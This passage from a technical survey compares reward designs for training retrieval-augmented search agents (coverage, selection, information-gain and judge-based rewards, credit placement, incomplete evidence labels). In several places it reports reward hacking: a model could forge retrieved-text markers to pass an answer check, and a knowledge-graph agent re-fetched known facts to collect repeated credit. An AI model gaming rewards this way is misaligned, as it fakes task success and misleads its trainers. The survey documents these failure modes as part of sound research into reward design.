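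The smaller model's baseline was also weak. Jin and colleagues' PPO agents, trained with a format reward and no retrieval bonus, averaged 0.308 and 0.360 on the same four sets at 3 and 7 billion parameters. StepSearch's complete method scored 0.294 and 0.362 with about 19,000 training questions, compared with 170,000 for the PPO agents. It may have learned more from each question, but the two systems also trained on different datasets. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) warns that, without a controlled setup, gains attributed to rewards like these may come from favourable test conditions.

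### Rewarding the choice of what to open

All the rewards so far depend on what the search engine returns. Some agents also choose which results to read, and that choice can have its own reward.

In Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEEDS*, each search returns a list of previews, with a title and a short excerpt for each passage. The agent then opens any number of the passages, or none. In the version trained with reinforcement learning, exact match is still the reward for the answer, and a separate selection reward has these parts:

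- The agent gains 0.15 the first time it opens a positive document.
- It loses 0.05 for each negative document it opens.
- If its final answer is wrong, it loses 0.15 for each positive document that appeared in the previews but that it never opened.

The total stays between $-0.6$ and $0.6$. For HotpotQA, a document is positive if its title matches the marked evidence, so bridge documents count. Other documents that contain the answer get neither a reward nor a penalty. Natural Questions needs no bridge documents in this scheme, and its labels come from answer match.

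If the agent opens the article on Curious and one irrelevant page, ignores a preview of the article on Spears, and answers "Houston", its selection reward is $0.15 - 0.05 - 0.15 = -0.05$. Reopening a good document, such as the article on Curious, adds no reward. The penalty for negative documents discourages the agent from opening everything. There is no penalty for missed documents when the answer is correct, so the agent has no reason to open a page once the preview provides enough information.

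The reward calculation also guards against fake retrieved text. A model could write the markers that enclose retrieved passages itself, put "McComb, Mississippi" between them, and pass a check that only looks for the answer there, without finding anything. The SEEDS program records which words the search software inserted and counts only those. If the retrieved passages don't match the agent's recorded choices, it cancels the selection reward and keeps only the answer reward.

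During training, the share of visible positive documents that the agent opened rose from 32% to 74% on Natural Questions and from 42% to 88% on HotpotQA. The share of opened documents that were positive rose from 32% to 43% on Natural Questions and from 35% to 46% on HotpotQA. The agent first opened more documents and later became more selective. Liu and colleagues report an improvement in average exact match from 37.1 to 39.3, with mixed results across question sets. They did not report results for this agent trained without the selection reward, so the reward's contribution to the answers is unknown.

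*GRASP* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter agent with a semantic search tool, which looks for similar meanings, and a keyword search tool. Both return single sentences, and a third tool opens the paragraph around a sentence. The reading reward is an F1 score that combines the precision and recall of the paragraphs the agent opened. With two gold paragraphs, an agent that opens exactly those two scores 1. Opening only one of them lowers recall and gives 2/3, while opening both along with eight others lowers precision and gives 1/3. The reward therefore discourages the agent from opening everything or stopping after one safe paragraph.

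The complete reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{reading}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{both tools}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{turns}}.$$

The answer term is token F1. The term for using both search tools is 1 only if each tool finds at least one gold document, so using one tool repeatedly isn't enough. The last term rewards finishing in fewer turns, but only when the answer's F1 is above 0.5.

Gandhi and colleagues capped the sum of the three additional terms at 1 to keep the answer as the main objective. Even so, a completely wrong answer after perfect searching and reading earns 0.85, more than a half-right answer with no credit for evidence. This reward for a failed attempt is much larger than the 0.1 in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

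On HotpotQA, the trained agent retrieved 90% of the gold passages and had an exact match of 0.53, compared with 74% and 0.45 for an existing Search-R1 model trained with GRPO. The systems also had different search tools, so the reward is only one possible cause of the difference. In a smaller experiment, removing the reading tool lowered exact match from 0.510 to 0.388, but that change also removed the reading reward and made every search return full paragraphs. Gandhi and colleagues note that the reward requires marked evidence for every question, and that the trained agent still sometimes answered before finding all the evidence it needed.

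## Rewarding coverage of all the evidence a question needs

Unlike a hit reward, evidence coverage rises with every gold document that a trajectory finds. If $D_1, \dots, D_T$ are the sets of documents that a trajectory's searches return, and $D^*$ is the evidence set, meaning all the gold documents for the question, then coverage is

$$C = \frac{|(D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_T) \cap D^*|}{|D^*|}.$$

This is recall measured over a whole trajectory instead of a single list of results. Finding the same document twice doesn't increase it, and the order in which documents are found doesn't matter.

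Hit and coverage rewards can produce very different training signals when every attempt fails. Suppose five attempts at a question that needs four documents all end in wrong answers, but four of them found one gold document each and the fifth found three. A hit reward gives all five the same bonus, so every advantage is 0. Coverage is 0.25 for the first four attempts and 0.75 for the fifth, which gives the fifth an advantage of 2 and the others $-0.5$.

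Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S3-R1*, give coverage the same weight as the answer:

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{EM}} + C}{2},$$

where $R_{\text{EM}}$ is the exact-match score. An agent that finds all the evidence and then answers wrongly gets 0.5. So does an agent that answers correctly from memory and finds nothing.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MuSiQue. Before they added synthetic questions, it averaged 0.441 exact match on HotpotQA and retrieved 72.1% of the gold documents, compared with 0.298 and 56.3% for Search-R1. But they also changed three other parts of the training algorithm and never tested the reward separately. On MuSiQue, average recall rose from 53.8% to 60.5%, but with eight attempts per question, recall was 69.9% for both models. The training seems to have made good searches more reliable without helping the agent find many new documents.

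### When an agent stops searching

Outcome rewards are hard to use when training small models with little computing power. Han, Jung and colleagues (*Can David Beat Goliath?*, 2026) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on four consumer graphics cards. They used 144 attempts per training step, compared with 3,072 in an earlier experiment on the same model. With so few attempts, most groups of attempts contain little or no useful searching. Some attempts still answer correctly from memory, so GRPO reinforces answering without a search, and the agent gradually stops using the search engine. Han and colleagues call this retrieval collapse.

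Their method, DAVID-GRPO, also gives equal weight to the answer and to coverage. It works as follows:

1. For the first 50 training steps, each group contains one recorded search by a larger model and four attempts by the model in training. Four recordings are enough for this whole phase.
2. For the next 215 steps, the model learns only from its own attempts.
3. If no attempt in a group earns the full reward during this second phase, the program cuts the best one off after the last search that found new evidence. The model tries to finish from there, and a better result replaces the group's worst attempt.

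To create each training question, a program picks a chain of linked Wikipedia articles, and a language model works backwards along the chain to write the question. The articles in the chain serve as the evidence set, so nobody has to mark the evidence by hand.

The table compares methods for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 144 attempts per step. The results are averages over six multi-hop question sets. Tree-GRPO rewards only the answer and branches new attempts off earlier ones.

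| Method | Exact match (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-GRPO | 10.7 | 0.00 |
| StepSearch | 7.8 | 1.11 |
| Search-R1 with a hit reward | 11.9 | 0.45 |
| DAVID-GRPO | 22.6 | 3.13 |

On questions about events after the model's training data ended, where memory is little help, DAVID-GRPO scored 36.9 and the hit-reward agent scored 16.7. On the four question sets with published results for Tree-GRPO at 3,072 attempts per step, the two methods scored almost the same, at 19.2 and 19.1.

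To test how much of this comes from coverage, Han and colleagues removed parts of the method in a version that used HotpotQA's own questions and marked evidence. All the agents below started from the same four recordings.

| Training after the recordings | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 16.5 | 36.0 |
| Answer and hit reward | 19.0 | not reported |
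| Answer and coverage | 20.0 | 33.5 |
| Answer, coverage and continuation from the best attempt | 22.0 | 37.7 |

For the smaller model, the coverage reward added 3.5 points and continuation another 2.0, although continuation also relies on coverage to choose where to cut. The share of HotpotQA questions for which the agent found all the evidence rose from 18.5% to 27.4% with the coverage reward, and to 31.6% with continuation added. The recordings mattered most, because without them the agent scored zero on every question set, even with the coverage reward.

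Coverage beats a hit reward by only one point here, and three repeated runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 1.7. For the larger model, coverage without continuation did worse than the answer reward alone. These results are good evidence for the full method but much weaker evidence for coverage itself.

Han and colleagues also replaced coverage with an F1 score, which penalizes irrelevant results. Suppose a question needs two documents and the first search returns three, of which one is gold. Coverage is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. If the second search returns three new documents, none of them gold, coverage stays at 1/2 but F1 drops to 0.25. The agent would have earned a higher reward by stopping after the first search, although it still lacked half the evidence. With this reward, searches on HotpotQA fell from 3.05 to 1.23 per question, and average exact match fell from 22.0 to 14.8.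 Gandhi and colleagues' F1 reward in GRASP is less exposed to this problem because it counts only the paragraphs the agent chose to open.

### Which search gets the credit

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* reports the most informative comparison so far, because it varies the evidence signal and the placement of the credit separately. Huang and colleagues built questions by combining facts from Wikidata, a public database, and recorded each question's steps and the Wikipedia passages that support each step.

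Their basic signal, Cov, is the fraction of steps for which the agent has retrieved every required passage. A step to find which university two people both attended needs a passage about each person, so retrieving only one of the two earns no credit. A stricter signal, Cov-Dep, credits a step only if the steps it depends on already have credit.

The two signals differ when a chain is missing its middle link. One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. It has three steps:

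- The monarch was Naratheinkha.
- Naratheinkha's father was Narathu.
- Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty.

In one attempt, the first search returned the passages for the monarch and the dynasty, but not the one for the father. Cov is 2/3. Cov-Dep is 1/3, because the dynasty gets no credit until the agent has evidence of who the father was. If a later search finds the father's passage, Cov rises by 1/3 and Cov-Dep by 2/3, and both end at 1.

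Each search earns only the amount by which it raises the signal above its previous maximum. Huang and colleagues tried two ways to use these gains:

- The whole-trajectory version adds a quarter of the total gain to the answer's F1, and GRPO gives the resulting advantage to every word the model wrote.
- The query version leaves the answer's advantage alone. It compares each search's gain with the gains of the other attempts at the same search step, standardises the difference as GRPO does, and adds half of it to the advantage of the words in that query.

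A small example shows how much the placement can matter. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a three-step question. In attempt A, it finds the evidence for one step in its first search but answers wrongly. In attempt B, it finds nothing and guesses the right answer. In the other three, it finds nothing and answers wrongly. The table gives the advantages of the words in each first query. These omit a factor for query length, and use the sample standard deviation, as Huang and colleagues do.

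| First query | Outcome only | Whole-trajectory bonus | Credit on the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A: evidence found, wrong answer | −0.45 | −0.30 | +0.45 |
| Attempt B: nothing found, right answer | +1.79 | +1.78 | +1.57 |
| Each of the other three | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.67 |

The whole-trajectory bonus only reduces the penalty on the good query, and it reduces the penalty on the wrong answer by the same amount. Crediting the query alone encourages the search and leaves the rest of attempt A with its advantage of −0.45.

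Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the same 14,000 questions in every run, with five attempts per question. About three-fifths of the questions had three or four hops. The test covered 3,197 questions from seven existing sets. Outcome-only training gave an average F1 of 51.25.

| Signal | Whole-trajectory bonus | Credit on the query | Query credit shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
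| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 | 50.39 |
| Cov | 52.64 | 54.34 | 52.22 |
| Cov-Dep | 52.82 | 52.96 | not tested |

The last column shows the results of a test of whether credit has to go to the search that earned it. At each search step, Huang and colleagues shuffled the credits among attempts at the same question, which kept the total credit the same but broke its link with what each query had found. Cov lost 2.12 points, and answer match fell below outcome-only training. Cov's loss was 3.73 points on the multi-hop sets and 0.39 on single-hop questions. Most of the benefit therefore depends on crediting the query that found the evidence.

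The lower score of Cov-Dep under query credit is harder to interpret. Rewarding a fact as soon as the agent finds it, even out of order, may work better. However, Cov was higher than Cov-Dep at some point in only 310 (about 4%) of the 7,680 training trajectories that Huang and colleagues examined. A gap of 1.38 points is large for two signals that differ so rarely, and the researchers report no repeated runs, so part of the gap may be due to chance. Cov's 3.09-point gain over outcome-only training is more convincing because Cov scored higher on all seven question sets.

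### Tied groups and good searches in failed attempts

Huang and colleagues also tested whether query credit helps mainly in tied groups, where all answers score the same, as when every attempt fails. They limited the credit to certain groups, with these results for Cov:

| Groups with query credit | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 51.25 |
| Only groups in which all answers scored the same | 52.07 |
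| Only groups in which answers scored differently | 54.02 |
| All groups | 54.34 |

Almost all of the gain remained without the tied groups. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since each restriction also reduces the total credit. Tied groups may have contributed so little because their attempts rarely differed in Cov-Dep. Of 768 groups sampled from the training logs, 183 had only zero-scoring answers, and the attempts differed in Cov-Dep in only 35 of those, about a fifth. In the rest, the attempts had made equal progress, so there was still nothing to learn from.

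In groups with some correct answers, GRPO penalises the good queries in failed attempts, such as attempt A's. Without using marked evidence, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They pooled the documents from the successful attempts at a question, called them silver documents, and counted a penalised search as probably correct if all its results were silver documents. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 43.97% of the penalised searches were probably correct by this measure. The share was higher in early turns, as one would expect if later mistakes spoil good beginnings.

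The estimate is rough but has some support. The researchers reviewed a sample of these searches by hand and judged 89% of them helpful. A judge model rated 83% of such searches helpful, compared with 17% of searches that returned no silver documents.

Wu and colleagues then reduced the penalties. If $c$ is the share of a search's results that are silver documents, a negative advantage $A$ becomes

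$$A' = (1 - c)\,A.$$

A search with an advantage of $-0.5$ and two silver documents among three results would get about $-0.17$. Searches that repeat earlier ones keep the full penalty, because an agent could otherwise avoid penalties by repeating similar queries. Reducing penalties in this way raised average F1 over seven question sets from 52.63 to 56.25. The complete method, which also balances positive and negative advantages for the final answer, reached 56.70. Halving the penalty for every search regardless of its results reached 55.1, so some of the benefit probably comes from penalising searches less in general.

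Silver documents exist only if at least one attempt at the question has an F1 of 0.7 or more, so the method does nothing for groups where every attempt fails. Its success supports the result of the tied-group test. In mixed groups, much of the value of search-level credit may come from cancelling penalties that good queries didn't deserve.

### Coverage on knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Britney Spears, place of birth, McComb). An agent explores the graph with commands, such as one that lists everything a person is linked to by a given relation. Each triple is a distinct item, so a program can check coverage exactly.

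Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, used this setting to train agents to retrieve the facts behind their answers. One of their test questions asks for an airline that has Embraer 195 aircraft and whose home airport bears the name of Margaret Kenyatta's father. Two existing agents correctly answered Kenya Airways but had retrieved only part of the evidence. The paper's agent, FoG, found the father, the airport, the airline and its aircraft in nine steps.

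The FoG reward combines rewards for the answer, for valid commands and for coverage. The coverage term credits each gold triple once, to the command that first retrieved it. Sun and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same questions with and without this term. The table gives averages over three random seeds for two question sets.

| | WikiWebQuestions: correct (%) | WikiWebQuestions: coverage (%) | GTSQA: correct (%) | GTSQA: coverage (%) |
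|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without coverage reward | 74.35 | 72.91 | 46.97 | 51.43 |
| With coverage reward | 76.93 | 78.34 | 50.52 | 58.64 |

The standard deviations across seeds were at most 0.6 points, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. This is the clearest evidence that a coverage reward can improve answers as well as retrieval, although graph commands are a much more structured environment than text search.

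Here too, the results depended on which turns received the reward. When Sun and colleagues gave all the coverage credit to the final turn, the agent answered 46.69% of GTSQA questions correctly, about the same as without any coverage reward. When they rewarded every retrieval of a gold triple, the agent learned to collect the same reward again instead of looking for missing evidence. 29.4% of its commands fetched gold triples it already had, compared with 8.6% when only the first retrieval counted, and coverage fell from 58.64% to 52.21%.

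### Why the earlier hit bonus didn't help

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, answer match scored 52.66 as a whole-trajectory bonus and coverage (Cov) scored 52.64, and both beat outcome-only training. These results don't support the explanation that Jin and colleagues' answer-match bonus lowered scores in three of four comparisons because it rewarded a single hit instead of coverage.

The two experiments differed in other ways. Jin and colleagues gave the bonus only for wrong answers, so the bonus never distinguished a correct answer based on evidence from a correct guess. Huang and colleagues gave it for correct answers as well. They also used F1 instead of exact match as the outcome reward, and trained on questions with more hops. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so it's unclear which of them turned a small loss into a small gain.

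The agent's starting state also matters, because a bonus for finding evidence can't do much for an agent that hardly ever searches. In experiments by Han and colleagues, the agent with a hit reward almost stopped searching when it trained without recordings. After the four recordings, the same kind of reward raised exact match from 16.5 to 19.0.

Coverage seems to work better than answer match when the credit goes to the query and the question has several hops. With credit going to the query, coverage scored 51.07 on the multi-hop sets and answer match scored 49.33. On single-hop questions, coverage scored 57.88 and answer match scored 58.03. This makes sense, because coverage can add little to answer match when a question needs only one document.

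### Finding evidence without using it

Higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean that an agent reads the evidence better. Huang and colleagues compared their outcome-only agent with one that received Cov credit for its queries, using 1,200 separate questions with marked evidence. Mean coverage was 27.51% for the outcome-only agent and 31.97% for the agent with Cov credit, with 2.45 and 2.55 searches per question. The agent with Cov credit found all the evidence for 167 questions, compared with 142 for the outcome-only agent, and none of it for 551, compared with 616.

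At equal levels of coverage, however, the Cov agent's answers were not consistently better, so its higher scores seem to come from finding more evidence rather than using it better. The comparison is imperfect because the two agents reached a given level of coverage on different questions. The result is still plausible because the extra credit applied only to the words of the queries. The words in which the agent interpreted the results and wrote its answer were trained only with the outcome reward.

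Some extra coverage also has no effect on the answer. One question asks for the institution where a historian of visual media has been a professor since 1966. Both agents found an introductory passage that names Robert Rosenstone and Caltech, and both answered correctly. The Cov agent also retrieved a passage about his career, which raised its coverage from 1/2 to 1 but added no new information about the institution.

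Poor use of evidence can limit small models more than missing evidence does. Han and colleagues gave their 1.5-billion-parameter agent the document that contained the answer to three-hop and four-hop MuSiQue questions. Adding it after the documents the agent had retrieved left exact match at 3.2% for three hops and lowered it from 2.5% to 1.7% for four. When it replaced one of the documents from the final hop, the scores rose, but only to 8.2% and 5.7%. The length of the text or its irrelevant passages were apparently part of the problem, and a coverage reward discourages neither.

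## Incomplete lists of gold evidence

A coverage reward is accurate only if the evidence set includes every document that could support the answer, and it rarely does. According to Han and colleagues, crowdworkers wrote each question in datasets such as HotpotQA and MuSiQue from a chain of documents and marked the supporting paragraphs in that chain. The labels give one set of documents that is enough to answer the question, but not the alternatives. For the perfume question, they would omit the magazine profile that also gives Spears's birthplace. Questions that a language model writes from a chain of articles have the same problem, because an article outside the chain may repeat a fact from it.

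### Unjudged documents in search evaluation

Researchers who test search engines have long faced this problem. They can't read millions of documents for every test query, so they use pooling, which means combining the top results from each competing system and having assessors judge only those. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) describes a recent example from TREC, a long-running series of shared search evaluations. The organisers pooled the top 35 documents from each submitted set of results and added the relevant documents that assessors had found while developing the topics. They dropped 16 topics because the assessor had judged more than 20% of the pool valuable, probably because so many relevant documents in the pool suggest that many more were left out.

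Standard scoring counts unjudged documents as irrelevant. This is reasonably fair to the systems that contributed to the pool, because assessors have judged their top results, but less fair to a new system that finds different documents. A search agent in training is always a new system in this sense because its queries keep changing.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how adding unjudged documents to a collection affects search results. The benchmark has 830 difficult questions and about 100,000 web documents, which the researchers expanded to about 9.8 million by adding general web pages. With their best retriever, recall in the first five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. This drop doesn't prove that the results got worse, because some of the new pages may have contained good evidence that nobody had judged. But a 32-billion-parameter model using this retriever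 also answered fewer questions correctly, 7.1% instead of 10.4%. In this case, most of the new pages near the top were probably distractions, and counting them as irrelevant was mostly right.

The number of alternatives can still be large. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of the benchmark with a general web collection of about 553 million documents. Its 57 questions have 6,695 relevance judgments, about 117 per question. The original benchmark averages 6.1 marked documents per question. Some of the 117 may be negative judgments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

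### What one missing label does to training

Suppose three trajectories all answer a two-document question correctly. A and B retrieve both gold documents. C retrieves one gold document and an equally good page that nobody labelled. The table uses the reward from *S3-R1*, which is the average of exact match and coverage.

| Trajectory | Exact match | Coverage | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
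| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | −1.15 |

The mean reward is 0.917 and the sample standard deviation is 0.144, so C's advantage is $(0.75 - 0.917)/0.144 \approx -1.15$. (With the population standard deviation, it would be −1.41.) If only the answer were rewarded, all three trajectories would have an advantage of 0. The missing label therefore makes training discourage a good search and a correct answer. Giving coverage less weight would not change these advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

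The error does less damage if some attempts fail. With two more trajectories that find nothing and answer wrongly, the rewards become 1, 1, 0.75, 0 and 0. C's advantage is then +0.39, compared with +0.73 under the answer reward alone, so training still encourages C, but less than it should.

The missing label sometimes has no effect. If all three trajectories use the unlabelled page in place of the same gold document, they all get 0.75 and every advantage is 0. The label also doesn't matter if C finds the unlabelled page in addition to both gold documents, because coverage doesn't penalise extra documents. A reward based on F1 does penalise them. With two gold documents and one unlabelled page, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 falls to 0.8 even though all three documents are useful.

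Random labelling errors should partly cancel out over thousands of questions, but systematic ones won't. If every gold document is an encyclopedia article, for example, the reward favours encyclopedia articles over equally reliable sources on every question.

### How complete are carefully checked labels?

BrowseComp-Plus shows how much work a good evidence list takes. It builds on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that came with answers but no supporting pages. Chen and colleagues collected the evidence in three stages:

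1. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to search the web for support. It returned a table that matched each clue in the question to a web page and a piece of text from that page.
2. They removed questions for which o3 gave no usable evidence or for which they couldn't download one of the pages. This left 1,005 questions.
3. Human annotators marked the text that justified each clue and checked that the evidence as a whole was enough to answer the question. If it wasn't, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up.

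Fourteen university students spent more than 400 hours on the work, or roughly 24 minutes per question, and 830 questions passed. When annotators cross-checked a sample of each other's work, they agreed more than 80% of the time on average.

The annotators also recorded which documents contained the final answer, an average of 2.9 per question. BrowseComp-Plus uses "gold documents" for only this group and "evidence documents" for the full set, which averages 6.1 per question. Elsewhere, "gold" usually covers the full set, so "answer documents" is a clearer name for the smaller group. An answer document doesn't have to state the answer word for word. If the question asks how many papers someone has published and the answer is 7, a list of that person's seven papers counts.

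Given all the marked documents, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, and annotators confirmed that the documents were enough to answer the rest. This is strong evidence that the lists are sufficient, but doesn't show they are complete. The other documents in the collection came from web searches on simpler parts of the questions, so some of them could easily support a clue too.

Later work relies heavily on these lists. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) counts a document as evidence only if its identifier is on the list. To decide whether an agent found enough evidence but failed to use it, the study uses the answer documents, which it describes as sufficient to derive the answer. Under Chen and colleagues' weaker definition, a page can qualify by containing the right name without showing that the person meets the question's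 other conditions. Some apparent failures to use evidence may therefore be failures to find the rest of it.

*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often careful annotators miss evidence. The benchmark contains questions about long PDF documents, which average 51 pages. Thirteen annotators marked the pages, regions and facts that support each answer. To audit these labels, four other annotators examined 150 cases from three models' outputs and classified pages the models had used as evidence.

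| Model | Required evidence missing from labels | Duplicate evidence | Related but not evidence | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 0 | 3 | 38 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 7 | 29 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 6 | 42 | 2 |
| All (share of 150) | 2.7% | 10.7% | 72.7% | 14.0% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that missing key evidence is rare, which is reasonable for a benchmark. For a coverage reward, duplicates also matter, because an agent that finds a duplicate instead of the marked page loses credit. Counting both, the rate is 20 of 150 cases, or about 13%. It was 22% for GPT-5.4, which suggests that disagreements with the labels may more often come from labeling errors when the model is good, though 50 cases per model are too few to establish this. The audit covers only pages that one of the three models used, and a single PDF probably contains less duplication than the web.

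### Fixing the labels

One remedy is a closed corpus, a fixed collection with few alternative sources for each fact. Searching it also takes fewer resources. Li, Huang and Yu (2026), in *RIVO*, built a compact collection for their training questions so that they could run long searches repeatedly without large-scale search infrastructure. However, a closed corpus makes the task less realistic, and it can lack the gold documents themselves.

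*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* found this problem in 3,321 of 9,000 training questions. A document that no attempt can retrieve lowers coverage equally for every attempt, which does no harm under GRPO. The answer reward does cause harm, because the groups for 866 of these questions still produced a training signal, which may largely reflect correct guesses from memory. The missing documents also affected comparisons between training methods, as Search-R1 ranked first with a repaired collection and third with the incomplete one.

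Another remedy is to list equivalent sources. Instead of one gold document for each fact, the dataset has a set $E_i$ of documents that all support fact $i$. If $D$ is the set of retrieved documents and the question needs $n$ facts, coverage becomes

$$C' = \frac{\text{number of facts } i \text{ for which } D \text{ contains a document from } E_i}{n}.$$

If the unlabelled page in the earlier example is added to the right set of equivalent pages, trajectory C gets full coverage, and finding two pages from that set earns no more than finding one. The tables behind BrowseComp-Plus match pages to clues, so someone could group its documents this way. But its annotators needed more than 400 hours to find one sufficient set per question. Finding all the equivalent pages would take much longer and could still miss some.

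It takes less work to stop treating unlabelled documents as wrong. Liu and colleagues do this in SEEDS for HotpotQA documents that contain the answer. An agent can therefore open the magazine profile of Spears without a penalty, but it earns no reward. An unlabelled page that links Spears to Curious still counts as negative, because it doesn't contain the answer, "McComb".

### Asking a judge about support

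A judge model can decide whether evidence supports an answer without consulting a list. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, used this approach to train an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about long documents and quotes its evidence. A retrieval program matches each quote to a region of a page. The judge sees the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and images of these regions. It gives scores from 0 to 5 for the correctness of the answer ($a$), the relevance of the evidence ($e_{\text{rel}}$) and its coverage ($e_{\text{cov}}$). The reward is

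$$r = \frac{a}{5} \cdot \frac{e_{\text{rel}} + e_{\text{cov}}}{10}.$$

A fully correct answer with relevance 4 and coverage 3 gets 0.7. A completely wrong answer gets 0 whatever its evidence, so good and bad searches get the same reward when every answer is completely wrong.

The labels and an independent judge gave different pictures of the trained model:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
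|---|---|---|
| Regions cited per answer | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Share of necessary evidence cited (%) | 39.9 | 51.3 |
| Precision against the labels (%) | 37.6 | 26.5 |
| Judged relevance where the trained model cites more (0–100) | 52.3 | 60.1 |

Measured against the labels, the trained model cited more evidence but with lower precision. However, the judge rated the evidence as more relevant on the 597 questions where the model cited more regions than before training. Liu and colleagues conclude that the extra citations tend to be supporting material that the annotators didn't mark. The labels included optional evidence, so the drop in precision isn't explained by the model citing material the annotators considered helpful but unnecessary.

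This is good evidence that precision against the labels underestimated how many citations were useful, but it doesn't show that all the extra citations were. The judge scored each answer's evidence as a whole, so a few better citations could have raised the score. When the researchers limited the trained model to as many citations as the original made, it cited only about 31% of the necessary evidence, less than the original's 39.9%. The trained model improved by citing more, and its individual citations did not become more accurate. The result also comes from a single training run.

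Judging also takes computing power. The run took about 85 GPU-hours on three processors, one of which only served the judge and the model that matched quotes to regions. If the judge is lenient, the problem can also change from missing credit to undeserved credit. In *InfoAgent* (2025), a judge model and an automatic relevance score were each used to check whether trajectories had found the entities a question depended on, and the judge gave partial credit to more trajectories. It may have recognised more good searches or accepted more bad ones.

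### Rewarding a gain in confidence

A reward can also do without both document labels and a judge. *IG-Search* uses only the reference answer, and measures how much more likely the model in training considers that answer after reading the documents from a search. The calculation for search $t$ works as follows:

1. The program takes the trajectory up to this search, including the retrieved documents and the model's summary of them. It calculates the log-probability of the reference answer, averaged over the answer's tokens, which are words or parts of words.
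2. It replaces the new documents and their summary with those from a random search for another question, and calculates the log-probability again. It does this three times.
3. It subtracts the average of the three results from the first one.

If $a^*$ is the reference answer, $c_t$ the real text and $c_t^{(j)}$ the text with random replacement $j$, the information gain is

$$IG_t = \log \pi(a^* \mid c_t) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\log \pi(a^* \mid c_t^{(j)}).$$

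In one example, the question is who was the father of the father of modern experimental psychology, and the answer is Maximilian Wundt. The first search returns a passage on Wilhelm Wundt that also names his parents. The average log-probability of the answer is −2.07 with this passage and −3.59 with random ones, a gain of 1.52. This raises the typical token probability from about 3% to 13%. A second search confirms the father's name, with a smaller gain of 0.74 because the name is already in the text.

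The unlabelled page in trajectory C would earn credit here if it made the answer more likely. The program adds this gain to the advantage of the words in the query, which provides a training signal even when every answer in a group is wrong. Such groups made up about 58% of the training batch at the start and 10% at the end.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, this reward raised average exact match over seven question sets from 0.405 to 0.430 (means over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.005). The comparison system already rewarded summaries that contained the reference answer, so the gain was in addition to any benefit from that form of answer matching. This reward increased the time per training step by only 6.4%, but it requires a short reference answer, which a request for a long report doesn't have.

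The model's confidence is a noisy measure of evidence. In another example, the model searches for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed and finds a passage that gives the correct year, 1889, but also mentions 1887. The probability of "1889" is about 66% with this passage and 84% with random ones, because the model could already answer correctly and the second date made it less certain. The gain is therefore −0.24, even though the search found the right answer. To limit this noise, *IG-Search* ignores gains between −0.5 and 0.5 and reduces losses (negative gains) larger than 0.5 to a tenth of their size. When losses counted in full, the model gradually dropped to nearly one search per question, compared with about 1.85 when they were reduced, and average exact match fell to 0.391.

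A more serious error occurs when a passage makes the right answer more likely without supporting it. Suppose the agent looking for Spears's birthplace retrieves the article on Bo Diddley, who also came from McComb. Language models often take candidate answers from the text they are given, so the article would probably raise the probability of "McComb". If, to invent some numbers, that probability is 2% with random passages, 10% with the article on Diddley and 30% with the one on Spears, the gains are $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ and $\ln 15 \approx 2.7$. A useless search could therefore receive about 60% as much reward as a good one. Comparing with random passages doesn't correct for this, because they come from other questions and are unlikely to mention McComb.

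The article on Curious, a bridge document, has the opposite problem. Its gain depends on whether the model can produce Spears's birthplace from memory. If the model can't, the gain may be close to zero, in which case the program will ignore the article.

The evidence reported for *IG-Search* doesn't show how common these errors are. Gains were larger in trajectories that ended in correct answers, and the trained model's searches more often returned text containing the answer, but both results could occur whether the text supported the answer or merely mentioned it. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), which uses a related reward, gives an example in which a search for a magazine returned a passage about a song and received −0.915. This shows that a passage on the wrong subject can score badly, but it doesn't test a passage that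 happens to contain the right answer.

*Dr. Free* (2026) checks multi-hop questions for shortcuts by comparing the probability of the answer given all the evidence with its probability given each passage alone. A question scores well only if the full evidence makes the answer more likely than any single passage does. This check would flag the Diddley article as a shortcut if that article alone made "McComb" as likely as the whole set did. Applied to individual searches, however, it could also reject the article on Spears, because a model that already connects her with the perfume could answer from that article alone.

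## Penalties and budgets for search calls

Most rewards for finding evidence give an agent no reason to stop searching. Evidence coverage counts every gold document retrieved so far, so another query can raise it but never lower it. The reward in *S3-R1* averages exact match and coverage. For a question with four gold documents, each new one retrieved adds 0.125 to the reward, even if the agent already has the right answer, and a useless search subtracts nothing.

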